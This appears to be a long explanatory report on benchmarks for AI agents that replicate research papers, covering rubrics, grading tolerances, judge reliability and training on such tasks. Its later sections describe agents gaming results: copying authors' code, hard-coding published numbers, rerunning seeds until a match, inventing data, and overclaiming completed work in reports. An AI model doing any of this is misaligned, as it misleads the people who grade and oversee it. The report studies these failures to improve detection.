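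It also helps to decide in advance what evidence would show whether each requirement has been met. *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers* (2026) describes a workflow that divides a paper into explicit targets and keeps an evidence record for each. The agent can't approve a claim until the claim passes checks that the agent doesn't control.

A task can leave out some of a paper's claims. Starace and colleagues exclude experiments that appear only in the appendix, and they sometimes name other parts of a paper to exclude. Computing power also limits the scope, since an agent with an hour can't train a model for a week. Designers can drop such experiments or accept smaller versions of them. The second option makes many more papers usable, but a grader then has to judge whether the smaller experiment still tests the original claim.

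### Details the paper leaves out

Suppose a paper reports that a training scheme raised the earnings of "working-age" participants by $1,000, but never defines working age. The study has 200 people aged 16–24, 600 aged 25–54 and 200 aged 55–64, and the average effects in these groups are $400, $1,200 and $700 respectively. If each group has the same proportion of trainees, the overall effect is the average of the group effects, weighted by group size.

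| Definition of working age | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| 16–64 | $940 |
| 16–54 | $1,000 |
| 25–64 | $1,075 |
| 25–54 | $1,200 |

All four definitions are defensible, but only one gives the published number. If an agent chooses another, a reader of the paper could not identify a mistake. Machine-learning papers have the same problem when they omit a setting such as the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step of training. Sometimes the paper includes the detail but it is hard to find, because the algorithm is in one section and its settings are in an appendix table. Finding it is a fair test of careful reading, but an agent that has to guess a missing detail succeeds partly by luck.

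PaperBench's addenda fill such gaps for both the agent and the judge with clarifications from the papers' authors. For some papers, Starace and colleagues also write a judge-only addendum with reference information to make grading more accurate. In the invented study, the shared addendum would define working age as 16–54. The judge-only addendum might list how many people should remain after each filter, so the judge could quickly spot a wrong sample.

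Anything an agent needs to pass should go in the shared addendum, and the judge's notes should only help the judge recognise a pass. If the age definition were only in the judge's notes, the agent would have to guess it and could lose marks for an honest choice.

Addenda arguably make the task easier than real replication, because they list a paper's omissions for the agent. A human replicator usually has no such list, and noticing that a definition is missing is part of the skill. Human replicators can often email the authors, but they have to know what to ask and may get no reply.

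The objection is right about what the score means, but the addenda are still worth keeping because without them some of the differences between agents would reflect lucky guesses. PaperBench therefore measures how well an agent carries out a fairly complete specification, and its scores probably overstate how well the same agent would do with the paper alone. Running agents both with and without the addenda would measure the difference. A designer who wants to test how agents handle ambiguity could leave the gaps in and accept any defensible answer, but would then need a grader who can tell which answers are defensible.

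### How close is close enough

If a paper reports a coefficient of 0.042 with a standard error of 0.015 and the agent gets 0.060, the grading rule determines whether the result counts as a match.

| Rule | Values it accepts | Does 0.060 pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Same sign | Anything above 0 | Yes |
| Inside the published 95% interval | 0.013 to 0.071 | Yes |
| Within 5% of the published value | 0.0399 to 0.0441 | No |

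The interval is 0.042 ± 1.96 × 0.015. The agent's answer is only 1.2 standard errors from the published one, but it is 43% too high.

A sign test suits a claim about direction, such as "training raises earnings", especially when the agent tests it on different data. The sign test is weak on its own because guesses often pass.

The interval rule suits new data, since a new sample would give a somewhat different answer even if both studies were perfect. Strictly, the rule should also allow for error in the agent's estimate. If the two estimates are independent and have standard errors *s*₀ and *s*₁, about 95% of honest replications of the same effect will satisfy

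|*b*₁ − *b*₀| ≤ 1.96 × √(*s*₀² + *s*₁²)

If both standard errors are 0.015, the accepted range widens to roughly 0 to 0.084. The interval rule also accepts a wider range of results when the published estimate is less precise. If the published standard error were 0.040, the rule would accept anything from −0.036 to 0.120, including an effect in the wrong direction.

A percentage tolerance suits an agent that has the original data and a full description of the method. If that agent answers 0.060 instead of 0.042, it used a different sample, variable or formula. But a tight tolerance is fair only if the description is complete. In the working-age example, a 5% tolerance would fail three of the four honest answers.

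A percentage tolerance can also be too strict for values near zero. If the published value is 0.001, a 5% band runs from 0.00095 to 0.00105, which is narrower than the rounding in the printed table. A designer can avoid this by accepting any difference up to 5% of the published value or half a unit in its last printed digit, whichever is larger.

Machine-learning results need more slack, because they vary with the seed, the starting value for the random numbers used in training. If scores have a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the paper averages *n*₀ runs and the agent averages *n*₁, the standard deviation of the gap between them is

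σ × √(1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁)

Suppose accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and both the paper and a perfect replication use one run. The gap between their results then has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, and the replication would fall outside a one-point tolerance 48% of the time. If both averaged five runs, this would happen 11% of the time. A designer therefore needs to know how much results vary between seeds before setting a tolerance, and may have to run the paper's original code several times to find out.

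Testing for a pattern instead, such as one method beating another, helps only partly, because a pattern can also reverse from one seed to another. If one method is truly better by half a point and σ is one point for each, a single run of each will put them in the wrong order 36% of the time. If the pattern must hold in all of ten independent setups, and a correct replication has a 95% chance of showing it in each, that replication will pass only 60% of the time.

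Hu, Pan and colleagues think final results depend too much on random seeds, software, data processing and computing budgets to be a reliable check. They grade only the code, without running it, on a five-point scale from absent to faithful. This avoids having to decide how close a result must be to the published one, but a program can score well and still crash.

### Trying the task out

The best way to test a task's requirements is to run a trial in which the designers grade a correct solution, an honest alternative, and a submission that reaches the right number by the wrong method. If the honest alternative fails, the task needs a clearer description or a looser tolerance. If the submission with the wrong method passes, the task needs another requirement. PAPERBENCHX used trials of this kind.

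Reading through the tasks is not enough to catch every error. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) inspected all their tasks by hand and removed the poor ones, but they still had to correct the captions in 17% of the tasks near the end of the project, after agents had trained on them for hundreds of rounds.

### Rubrics written by machine

People take a long time to write rubrics, but the models of early 2025 could not write reliable ones for PaperBench on their own, even after a lot of work on the prompts. People could not easily fix a poor draft either, because a rubric with hundreds of requirements takes so long to review. Starace and colleagues thought it more promising to have people and models write rubrics together, or to have models criticise the rubrics.

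Models have improved since then. *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared machine-written rubrics for paper reproduction with human ones. Scores from the best of its four methods agreed with scores from the reference rubrics almost as well as a human baseline did. But the machine-written rubrics were often too detailed, tended to produce high scores and adapted less well to a paper's field. This upward bias makes every agent look better at replication than it is, though it may not change which agent comes first.

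A rubric can also depend on which model wrote it. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric-based grading, cites evidence that rubrics written by the same model are consistent, but those written by different models differ considerably. Developers who start using a different model to write rubrics may therefore be unable to compare new scores with old ones.

### Replica

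Falck and colleagues at the AI company Inherent used machine-written rubrics to build Replica, a set of 310 tasks from 100 papers. In each task, the agent gets a paper with one figure removed and has to reproduce it by running experiments. It has an hour and a seventh of an Nvidia H200, a powerful GPU. If the original experiment is too big for these limits, the agent should run the most faithful smaller version it can. It loses marks for shrinking an experiment that would have fitted.

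Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finds the figures and their captions, and software then removes the figures from the papers. Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task without seeing the missing figure, so that the rubric concentrates on the scientific claim instead of details such as the range of an axis. The judge, GPT-5.5, does see the original. It has ten minutes to inspect the agent's files and logs, and can rerun the code. It gives a mark between 0 and 1 for each of five things:

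- how closely the new figure resembles the original
- how well it supports the paper's claim
- whether the experiment tests what the paper describes
- how well the agent used its time and computing power
- whether the agent followed the rules and reported honestly

The score is the average of the five, with no fixed numerical tolerance. An agent can get credit for admitting that part of a result didn't reproduce.

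Hiding the figure from the rubric-writer can lead to errors in the rubric. One rubric covers a 2002 paper on LSTMs, a type of neural network. The rubric-writer inferred from the text and a similar figure that the missing plot should compare two versions of the network. The rubric gives 0.5 as an example mark for visual resemblance if an agent draws a curve for only one version. If the inference was wrong, a perfect copy of the original would lose marks unless the judge noticed the conflict and overruled the rubric.

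Falck and colleagues checked the judge against 19 people who had PhDs or were studying for them. They compared two versions of the judge, one using the task-specific rubrics and one using the same general instructions for every task. They chose ten tasks on which the two versions disagreed most, and the 19 people ranked six attempts at a task without knowing which agent had made them.

The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares two rankings pair by pair. If there are no ties,

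τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A τ of 0 is what unrelated rankings would average, and 1 means that the rankings are identical.

| Rankings compared | τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge and a person | 0.19 | About 60% |
| General judge and a person | 0.15 | About 58% |
| Two people | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge, run twice | 0.66 | 83% |

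When the two judges disagreed about a pair, people sided with the rubric judge 63% of the time. The *p*-value was 0.109, so a preference at least this strong would appear about one time in nine even if people had none. Inherent's announcement, *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), presents the study as a way to validate that the judge captures experts' "research taste", but the results give that only weak support. The cases were deliberately difficult, and even the experts often disagreed with one another. Still, the rubric judge's clearest advantage was its consistency, which doesn't show that its judgments were right.

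The study also tested rankings, not the wording of the rubrics. PaperBench checked its rubrics' requirements directly, which gives better evidence that each one is correct but would be very hard to do for thousands of papers.

### Training Faraday

Replica is mainly for training. Its 242 machine-learning tasks are for practice, and 68 tasks from papers that apply AI to other sciences are held back for testing. Falck and colleagues used the practice tasks to train Faraday, an agent that began as Qwen3.6-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Faraday plans the experiments and checks the results, but leaves the programming to a much larger model in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. That model was GPT-5.4 mini for most of the training and GPT-5.5 at the end.

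The training method was reinforcement learning. In each round, Faraday made eight attempts at each of ten tasks, and the judge scored them. The training software then compared each attempt's score *r*ᵢ with the average of the other seven:

advantage = *r*ᵢ − (sum of the other seven scores) ÷ 7

Faraday never saw the rubrics. An attempt that scored 0.7 when the others averaged 0.5 has an advantage of 0.2, and the software adjusts the model to make the choices made in that attempt more likely. If the advantage is negative, the software makes them less likely.

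An hour's work includes good and bad decisions, and one score can't separate them. So late in training, the judge also estimated how much each step had contributed, and the software gave more weight to the important steps. When the researchers removed this feature in a test, performance collapsed after about 50 rounds. They also averaged three readings by the judge to reduce noise.

Faraday outscored both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the practice tasks and 60% of the test tasks. On the test tasks, its average score was 6% higher than Claude's and 8% higher than GPT-5.5's. Faraday used GPT-5.5 as its programmer, so the 8% difference shows what a small trained manager added to the larger model. Rewriting GPT-5.5's instructions 24 times, using feedback from the judge, did not close the gap. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so these results don't show how Faraday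 compares with the best current agents.

The logs contain examples of Faraday following better scientific practice than GPT-5.5 working alone. When training failed on the LSTM paper, Faraday's programming tool tried to set the network's values by hand, but Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network properly. GPT-5.5 alone steered its network towards the desired behaviour and then picked a favourable version to plot. Falck and colleagues chose such examples from the cases where Faraday had its largest leads, so they don't show how often Faraday works this way.

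People also ranked the agents' attempts 41 times, always in cases where the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 above both rivals. They put Faraday first in 29 rankings (71%), compared with the third expected by chance. This is good evidence that the judge is usually right when it scores Faraday well ahead, but it doesn't show that people would prefer Faraday on a typical task.

### What training does to the test

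The 73% figure is of little use as a test result. Training lasted 659 rounds of ten tasks, so each of the 242 practice tasks came up about 27 times, and Faraday made eight attempts each time. Falck and colleagues argue that contamination is not a serious problem in Replica, because no model has been trained on a record of the work behind the original figures. That argument is reasonable for Claude and GPT-5.5, but Faraday had been trained to do that work on the same tasks.

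The 60% figure is better evidence because the papers were new to Faraday's training and came from other fields. But the judge, the instructions and the five criteria were the same as in training, so Faraday could have become better at replication, better at producing work that GPT-5.5 scores highly, or both. Hiding the rubrics makes it harder to exploit a particular checklist, but an agent can still learn from tens of thousands of scores what kinds of work a judge tends to score highly.

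In *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026) had a model edit its answers to 105 health questions to satisfy machine-written rubrics, then graded the edited answers with rubrics written by experts. The edits did not improve the expert scores when a small Qwen model had written the rubrics, and improved them only slightly when Claude Opus 5 had. Edits that made answers fail the machine-written rubrics lowered the expert scores substantially. This suggests that machine-written rubrics are more useful for detecting bad work than as a target for improvement. The experiment edited answers and did not train a model, so the result may not carry over to replication.

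Some of Replica's results, however, are evidence against simple memorisation. Falck and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rewrite ten tasks in two ways, changing either the dataset or the claim. Many of the new claims reversed the original, which made a remembered result much less useful. Faraday beat GPT-5.5 on 19 of the 20 new tasks, but the same judge did the scoring, and nobody had compared its scores with people's on tasks like these.

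Errors in papers would also matter more in large-scale training than in a test, where a wrong target loses an agent a few marks. Training on a wrong target can reward the agent for finding a way to make a false result appear. Falck and colleagues estimate that three leading machine-learning conferences could supply 36,000 tasks a year, and accept that some of those results will not replicate. They chose well-known papers to limit the problem, and their current rubrics give some credit for honestly reporting a mismatch. They say a larger collection would need judges that can recognise when a result does not replicate.

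The best check on Faraday would be a benchmark that its developers did not train on, with rubrics written by people and a different model as the judge. PaperBench has suitable rubrics, and Falck and colleagues mention it as a possible future test for a more general agent. It would stay a useful test only while developers kept its papers and rubrics out of training.

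## Grading attempts and detecting false successes

When the answer is a number in a fixed format, a short program can check whether an attempt meets the task's requirements. Kohler and colleagues, for example, only need to compute how far each coefficient is from the published one. Such a program costs almost nothing, gives the same grade every time and is unaffected by how confident the report sounds.

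Programs can still grade badly. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examines multiple-choice tests in which some models ramble instead of giving a letter. One grading rule assigned each unclear answer to one of the options, and another counted it as no answer. On identical outputs, Llama-3.2-11B scored 74.1% under the first rule and 52.2% under the second. The choice of rule did not change the scores of three models that gave clear letters. Units, rounding and file formats can cause similar grading errors in replication tasks. In CORE-Bench, grading mistakes lowered a strong agent's score until people reviewed its answers.

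A simple program could not grade most of PaperBench, because correct code can take many forms. For example, an agent can write code that sorts rewards into 32 bins in any file and with any variable names. An expert can recognise all the correct versions, but Starace and colleagues found that grading one submission by hand took tens of hours. They therefore built SimpleJudge, which uses a language model to grade submissions.

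### How SimpleJudge grades one leaf

SimpleJudge grades every leaf of the rubric separately, in five steps.

1. **It filters the files.** It keeps the kinds of file that the judge may see for that type of leaf, and drops folders of installed software.
2. **It checks whether they fit.** A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window and measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If the files fit with 10,000 tokens to spare, the judge gets them all. If not, the model sees a list of file names and ranks them by relevance to the leaf. SimpleJudge then adds files from the top of the list, up to ten, until it runs out of room.
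3. **It assembles the prompt.** This contains the paper, both addenda, the leaf's requirement, some neighbouring requirements for context, and the selected files.
4. **The model gives a verdict.** It first describes what a correct solution would look like, then compares the submission with that description, and finally gives a 1 or a 0 with its reasons. It can't give half marks.
5. **A second model, GPT-4o, extracts the score** from the written answer.

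The judge rereads much of the same material for each leaf, so grading an average submission takes about 50 million input tokens, or roughly 120,000 per leaf. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, grading costs about $66 per paper, or $10 for the Code-Dev version.

The second step can cause errors when a submission is large. The model is instructed to assume that it has received all the files and to treat anything missing as a failure. If the correct code is in a file with an uninformative name, the ranking may leave it out, and the judge would fail a leaf that the agent had met. SimpleJudge also runs no code itself, and relies on the log and output of the clean rerun and its own reading of the program.

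### Testing the judge

Starace and colleagues built a test called JudgeEval to measure how often SimpleJudge is right. They took partial replications of five papers, four from PaperBench and one from its development set. Some were written from scratch, and others were modified versions of the original authors' code. People graded every leaf, and the researchers treated those grades as correct.

The main measure combines precision, here the share of the judge's passes that people also passed, and recall, the share of the people's passes that the judge also passed. The F1 score is

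F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

and is high only if both are high. The table shows average F1 scores across the five papers.

| Judge model | F1, all leaves | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.46 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.78 | $8 |
| GPT-4o | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.83 | $120 |
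| o1-mini | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 0.80 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.94 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.88 | $830 |

The researchers chose o3-mini because o1 cost more than twelve times as much for a gain of 0.01. They estimate that an expert would cost about $1,200 per paper, for 12 hours at $100 an hour.

The judge was much better at checking results than at checking code, but the agents of early 2025 earned nearly all their credit from code. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, scored 35.4% on Code Development leaves and less than 2% on each of the other two types. The judge was therefore least reliable on the leaves that most distinguished one agent from another.

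JudgeEval is also small. Its five submissions have many leaves, but a judge that misinterprets one program may grade dozens of that program's leaves incorrectly. Code adapted from the authors' own may also contain different mistakes from code that an agent wrote. An F1 of 0.83 shows that SimpleJudge was useful on these five papers, but it is weaker evidence of how accurately SimpleJudge would grade a new agent's work on the other sixteen.

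### How judge errors change a score

Suppose that an agent has truly met a share *s* of the leaves, and ignore the weights for simplicity. The score the judge reports is then

observed score = *s* × (pass rate on met leaves) + (1 − *s*) × (pass rate on unmet leaves)

Suppose a judge correctly passes 85% of the rubric leaves an agent has met and wrongly passes 15% of those it hasn't. An agent with a true score of 20% would get 0.2 × 85% + 0.8 × 15% = 29%, and one with a true score of 80% would get 71%. The judge's errors raise the weak agent's score and lower the strong one's, shrinking the gap between them from 60 points to 42.

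The next table adds a stricter judge and a more lenient one, also invented.

| Judge | Passes met leaves | Passes unmet leaves | A true 20% becomes | A true 80% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed | 85% | 15% | 29% | 71% |
| Strict | 75% | 5% | 19% | 61% |
| Lenient | 95% | 25% | 39% | 81% |

All three judges shrink the gap to 42 points, because the gap depends only on the difference between a judge's pass rates for met and unmet leaves, which is 70 points for each judge. They are also equally accurate, if accuracy is the average of their success rates on the two kinds of leaves. But the same weak submission gets 19% from one judge and 39% from another, so anyone comparing two published scores needs to know whether the same judge produced them.

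Having many leaves doesn't solve this. If the even-handed judge's errors on 400 leaves are independent, chance typically moves the score by only about 1.8 points. But the weak agent's 9-point bonus stays the same however many leaves the rubric has.

If researchers know the two pass rates, they can reverse the calculation:

*s* = (observed score − pass rate on unmet leaves) ÷ (difference between the pass rates)

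For the weak agent, this gives (29 − 15) ÷ 70, or 20%. The correction assumes that the judge makes the same kinds of mistake on every agent's work. If the judge grades tidy, well-documented code more leniently, one agent could score higher than another without meeting any more requirements, and the formula wouldn't detect this.

By the same arithmetic, an F1 score doesn't carry over easily from one set of submissions to another. When an agent has met 80% of the leaves, the even-handed judge has an F1 of 0.90 on its passes. When the agent has met only 20%, the same judge's F1 falls to 0.69, because most leaves are unmet and wrong passes make up a larger share of all passes.

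### Newer judges

Models have improved since JudgeEval. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, tested 18 models on 2,458 yes-or-no requirements that people had also graded. On records of agents doing programming work, the best judge, GPT-5.4, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet requirements) of 89.4%. It was about as reliable as a person, since human graders averaged 90.5% against the final agreed answers. At GPT-5.4's accuracy, a true gap of 60 points between two agents would be measured as about 47.

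The researchers had first removed requirements that were ambiguous or impossible to check, so judges may do worse on a rubric that still has some. They found two common kinds of error. Some judges treated partial evidence as full compliance, and others added conditions that the requirement didn't contain. On the programming tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more permissive. The best models therefore differ in strictness, as the invented judges in the table do, and changing the judge model can change every score in a benchmark.

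Peng and colleagues also found that giving a judge four or five requirements at once made every tested model less accurate on programming tasks, often by more than 10 points. This supports SimpleJudge's expensive practice of grading one leaf at a time. Starace and colleagues had tried merging the lower branches of a rubric so that the judge graded each group together. This cut the cost tenfold with little loss in grading quality on one submission, but they also saw it perform badly.

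Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helped, and most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. More votes don't correct a mistake that a model makes every time. The three leading models shared only about a fifth of their errors on the programming tasks, so a panel of different models might correct more errors.

With a good rubric, a cheap model can be good enough to grade exams. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports that small models with a rubric gave nearly the same scores as the most expensive ones, and that scores rose without a rubric. But exam answers are short, and the rubric contains the official solution. A replication is more like the programming records that Peng and colleagues used, which averaged 49,400 tokens. The small models were clearly worse at grading those records.

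Judges may also find a fault but not penalize it enough. In one experiment in *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026), a model correctly marked a planted flaw as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but didn't lower the score as far as its rubric required. In 17 of 23 cases, it rounded the overall mark up just enough to recommend acceptance. The paper suggests that models should only list the faults, and that ordinary code should calculate the verdict.

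Salunkhe and colleagues do something close to this in RECLAIM. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 5, reads each agent's files and logs and traces every reported number to the run that produced it. If the evidence is unclear, it can write scripts to recalculate a result from the saved output, which SimpleJudge can't do. It scores each run from 0 to 10 and records any violation and its severity. If there is a serious violation, a separate program sets the score to zero.

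Three people also graded all 396 runs that started, without seeing the auditor's marks. The auditor's verdicts on whether a paper had been reproduced had an F1 of 0.82 against their grades. This score measures something different from SimpleJudge's 0.83, because SimpleJudge's errors are spread over hundreds of small decisions, while each of the auditor's errors changes the result for a whole paper.

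*Can Coding Agents Reproduce Findings in Computational Materials Science?* (2026), a benchmark, had similar success with a model grading on a five-point scale. Across 40 runs, the model's and experts' scores were within one point of each other 80% of the time, and the model was slightly stricter. That is good enough for averages over many runs, but a researcher who wants to know whether one particular paper reproduced would need more certainty.

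### Copied code

Even an accurate judge can pass an attempt that succeeded for the wrong reason. In the simplest case, an agent finds the authors' code online and submits it as its own. The usual sign is a forbidden web address in the agent's log.

PaperBench's monitor is a simple text search that saves the lines around each banned address for a person to review. Starace and colleagues disqualified 10 of their 646 runs (1.5%) this way and set their scores to zero. Six of the ten were by Gemini 2.0 Flash, three by DeepSeek-R1 and one by GPT-4o. No runs by o1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the highest-scoring models, were disqualified.

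The 1.5% is a minimum because the search finds only addresses on the list. An agent could use a copy of the repository on another site, or install a package that contains the same method. Comparing the submission with the authors' code would catch some of these cases, though two correct programs for the same algorithm may look alike even if they were written independently. PaperBenchX's offline rerun stops a script from fetching code or results while it runs, but doesn't stop an agent from using ones it downloaded earlier.

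A monitor also depends on logs that the agent hasn't altered. Salunkhe and colleagues acknowledge that their agents had permission to edit the command logs in their own evidence folders, and that no check would have detected an edit. They tell the auditor to treat the folder's contents as unverified claims. It would be safer to keep a copy of the log where the agent can't reach it.

### Remembered code and results

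A model that saw the original authors' code in training can reproduce parts of it without visiting any website, so the log will contain nothing suspicious. Almost all of PaperBench's papers had code online. Starace and colleagues thought their own tests were probably unaffected because the papers were so recent. They added that the original authors' code was often incomplete and lacked the `reproduce.sh` script that PaperBench requires.

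Developers still use the papers to test much newer models. *ReproAgent* (2026), published in August, reports PaperBench Code-Dev scores for a system running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, both released more than a year after the conference. Starace and colleagues released PaperBench publicly, so newer models may have seen the rubrics that the benchmark hides from agents.

The gaps in the authors' code only partly protect against memorization, because an agent that remembers a paper's central algorithm can write the missing script itself. Code-Dev is the most exposed version because it gives full credit for code that nobody has run. This doesn't prove that recent scores are inflated, and the effects of memorization are hard to separate from skill, since newer models are also better programmers. But a high PaperBench score from a late-2026 model is weaker evidence of ability than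 the same score would have been in early 2025.

*ReproAgent* also tests several scaffolds on the same model, Gemini 3 Flash. Every scaffold can draw on the same model's memory, so a difference between their results is more likely to come from the scaffolds. Comparing an old model with a new one doesn't control for memory in this way.

Each direct test for memorisation covers only part of the problem. SocSci-Repro-Bench asked agents to identify anonymised papers, but a model could remember a piece of code without knowing which paper it came from. OpenAI keeps a private set of PaperBench papers, and lower scores on that set would be a sign of memorisation. However, the code for those papers may still be public even though the rubrics are private, so the comparison would mainly show whether a model had memorised the public rubrics.

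Using newer papers reduces the risk of memorization only for a while. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes ResearchCodeBench, a benchmark that uses papers from 2024 and 2025 because they appeared after the tested models' training data ended. Salunkhe and colleagues used papers from a conference in late 2025, but all four of their agents were newer still. They warn that a remembered fix would count as a success. The risk is lower for the one-third of their papers whose authors never released code. Agents did worst on those papers, but the work was also harder, so we can't tell from the drop how much memory helped on the others.

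### Hard-coded numbers

An agent can also copy the published number from the paper into its program. A clean rerun doesn't catch this, because the program prints the same number again, so a person or a model has to check the code for values that no calculation produced. Kohler and colleagues used a model for this check, and the 42 runs with possible hard-coding scored slightly worse on average than the 293 without it.

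Some suspicious results are stronger evidence of cheating than others, so Ye and colleagues rate them on a four-point scale. The worst rating is for clear cases, such as copying a provided answer or inventing evidence. A milder one is for runs that are mostly legitimate but contain an unexplained jump. With such a scale, a benchmark can disqualify only the clear cases and have a person review the other suspicious runs.

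Reading the code won't catch an agent that computes every number honestly but keeps trying until one matches. Suppose a faulty method has a 10% chance of landing within the tolerance by luck. After ten attempts with different random seeds, the chance that at least one lands there is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 65%

A long series of nearly identical runs in the log, with only the last one in the report, is a sign that the agent reran the experiment until the result matched. Averaging over several seeds, or fixing the seed in advance, removes most of the advantage of doing this. Under Salunkhe and colleagues' rubric, a result that varies between runs needs one of these safeguards to score a 10, but a single lucky draw can still score a 9, which counts as a reproduction.

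### Invented data and misplaced results

Some agents make up their input data. A reviewer might notice an input file that the agent never downloaded, or a random-number generator where the paper used real measurements. The weaker runs on BixBench3 contained such placeholder files. Tracing each result back to its source catches many of these cases. It also catches a more common error, which is reporting a real number from the wrong experiment.

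In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that agents had written about open research problems. An earlier audit by a language model had failed 114 of 135 submissions for integrity problems. The researchers checked 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong run, measure or experiment. The papers were not replications, but an agent replicating a paper could easily make the same mistake when it runs the paper's method alongside several comparison methods.

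Checking whether a number appears in the agent's files is therefore a poor safeguard, because it accepted 87–95% of the misplaced numbers. The researchers built a stricter program that also checks whether the words around a number identify the right result. Of the 85 claims it approved, people could trace 78 (92%) to a proper source. But it approved only 23% of all claims, and most of the rest were sound too. A person needs to review any number that fails this check, and the failure is not evidence of cheating.

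A language model given the same evidence found more of the sound claims but accepted about three times as many misplaced ones. In a sample of 30 whole submissions, a second judge passed twice as many as the original judge, though both ranked the groups of agents in the same order.

Tracing a report's numbers back to experiment runs won't catch an agent that invents a dataset and then runs a real experiment on it, because every number will lead back to a real run. Someone also has to check where the data came from.

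### Reports that claim too much

An agent may do part of the work and report that it did everything. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) by asking agents to review sets of files. They counted a file as read if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unread. In 80.4% of those runs, its report either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unread files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as those that had opened every file.

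Reviewing files is much simpler than replicating a paper, so these rates may not apply to replication. But RECLAIM reports the same problem there. Its agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed only 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43, and the auditor confirmed 10. DeepSeek-V4-Flash underreported its successes, claiming 19 reproductions when the auditor confirmed 27.

A report that doesn't match the log is a sign that the agent has overclaimed. Graders can guard against this by grading the log and output instead of the report. Salunkhe and colleagues describe a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from the ICML conference. The challenge's organisers told their judge not to trust the agents' own assessments, and they rechecked every claim that a paper's result was false. Grading the log works only if it records enough to show what the agent ran and with which settings.

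SimpleJudge only partly follows the safeguard. Each agent in PaperBench is asked to write a README describing what it achieved, and the judge receives this file when grading every type of leaf. The README can help the judge find the right code in a large submission, but if it is confidently worded, the judge could also mistake a half-finished experiment for a complete one. Starace and colleagues leave testing judges on deliberately deceptive submissions to future work.

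## What a replication score shows

A PaperBench score depends on the model, the scaffold, the time limit, the set of papers and the judge. In the benchmark's first results, changing the scaffold alone reversed the ranking of two models.

### The scores of April 2025

Starace and colleagues ran six models on all 20 papers, three times each, with a 12-hour limit. Their main scaffold, BasicAgent, gave the model a command line, a Python tool, a web browser and a file reader, and let it stop whenever it decided it had finished. All the models except Claude 3.5 Sonnet often stopped early, claiming the replication was complete or they had hit a problem they couldn't solve. They usually justified stopping by saying they had been asked for only a partial replication.

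The researchers then wrote IterativeAgent, which removed the option to stop and repeatedly prompted the model to take only the next step. They tested three of the models with it.

| Model | BasicAgent | IterativeAgent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 21.0% | 16.1% |
| o1 | 13.2% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.0% | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 4.1% | Not tested |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.2% | Not tested |
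| o3-mini | 2.6% | 8.5% |

With BasicAgent, Anthropic's Claude scored well above OpenAI's o1. With IterativeAgent, o1's score nearly doubled, Claude's fell by almost a quarter, and o1 overtook Claude. Starace and colleagues think the new prompts happened to suit OpenAI's models. They suspect that Claude could have beaten o1's 24.4% if they had kept the old prompts and only stopped it from ending its runs early.

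The published margins of error also leave out the variation between papers. Claude's 21.0% has a standard error of 0.8 points, which covers only the variation between repeated runs on the same 20 papers. Its average on a single paper ranged from 5% for one on reinforcement learning to 41% for one on statistical inference. Treating the 20 papers as a sample of those Claude might have faced raises the standard error to about 2 points.

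Single runs vary even more. With IterativeAgent, o3-mini attempted the same statistical inference paper three times and scored 68%, 54% and 14%. The 68% was the highest score any model got on any paper, although o3-mini had the lowest average with BasicAgent. Starace and colleagues recommend running each agent several times.

### Later scores

Developers have since run PaperBench under different conditions. For its GPT-5.2 system card, released in December 2025, OpenAI used only 10 of the 20 papers, each needing less than 10 gigabytes of outside data. It turned off web browsing and set the model's reasoning effort to "high". GPT-5.2 scored one percentage point below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the company's best model on the test at the time. Later that month, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex, with reasoning effort set to "Extra High", had outscored both.

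OpenAI's results on ten papers rank its own models, but they can't be compared directly with the April 2025 scores, which cover all twenty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 27% on its ten best papers and 13% on the other ten, so the choice of papers can change a score considerably. Ten papers picked at random would typically give a score within about 2 points of the full set's, but OpenAI picked its ten by data size.

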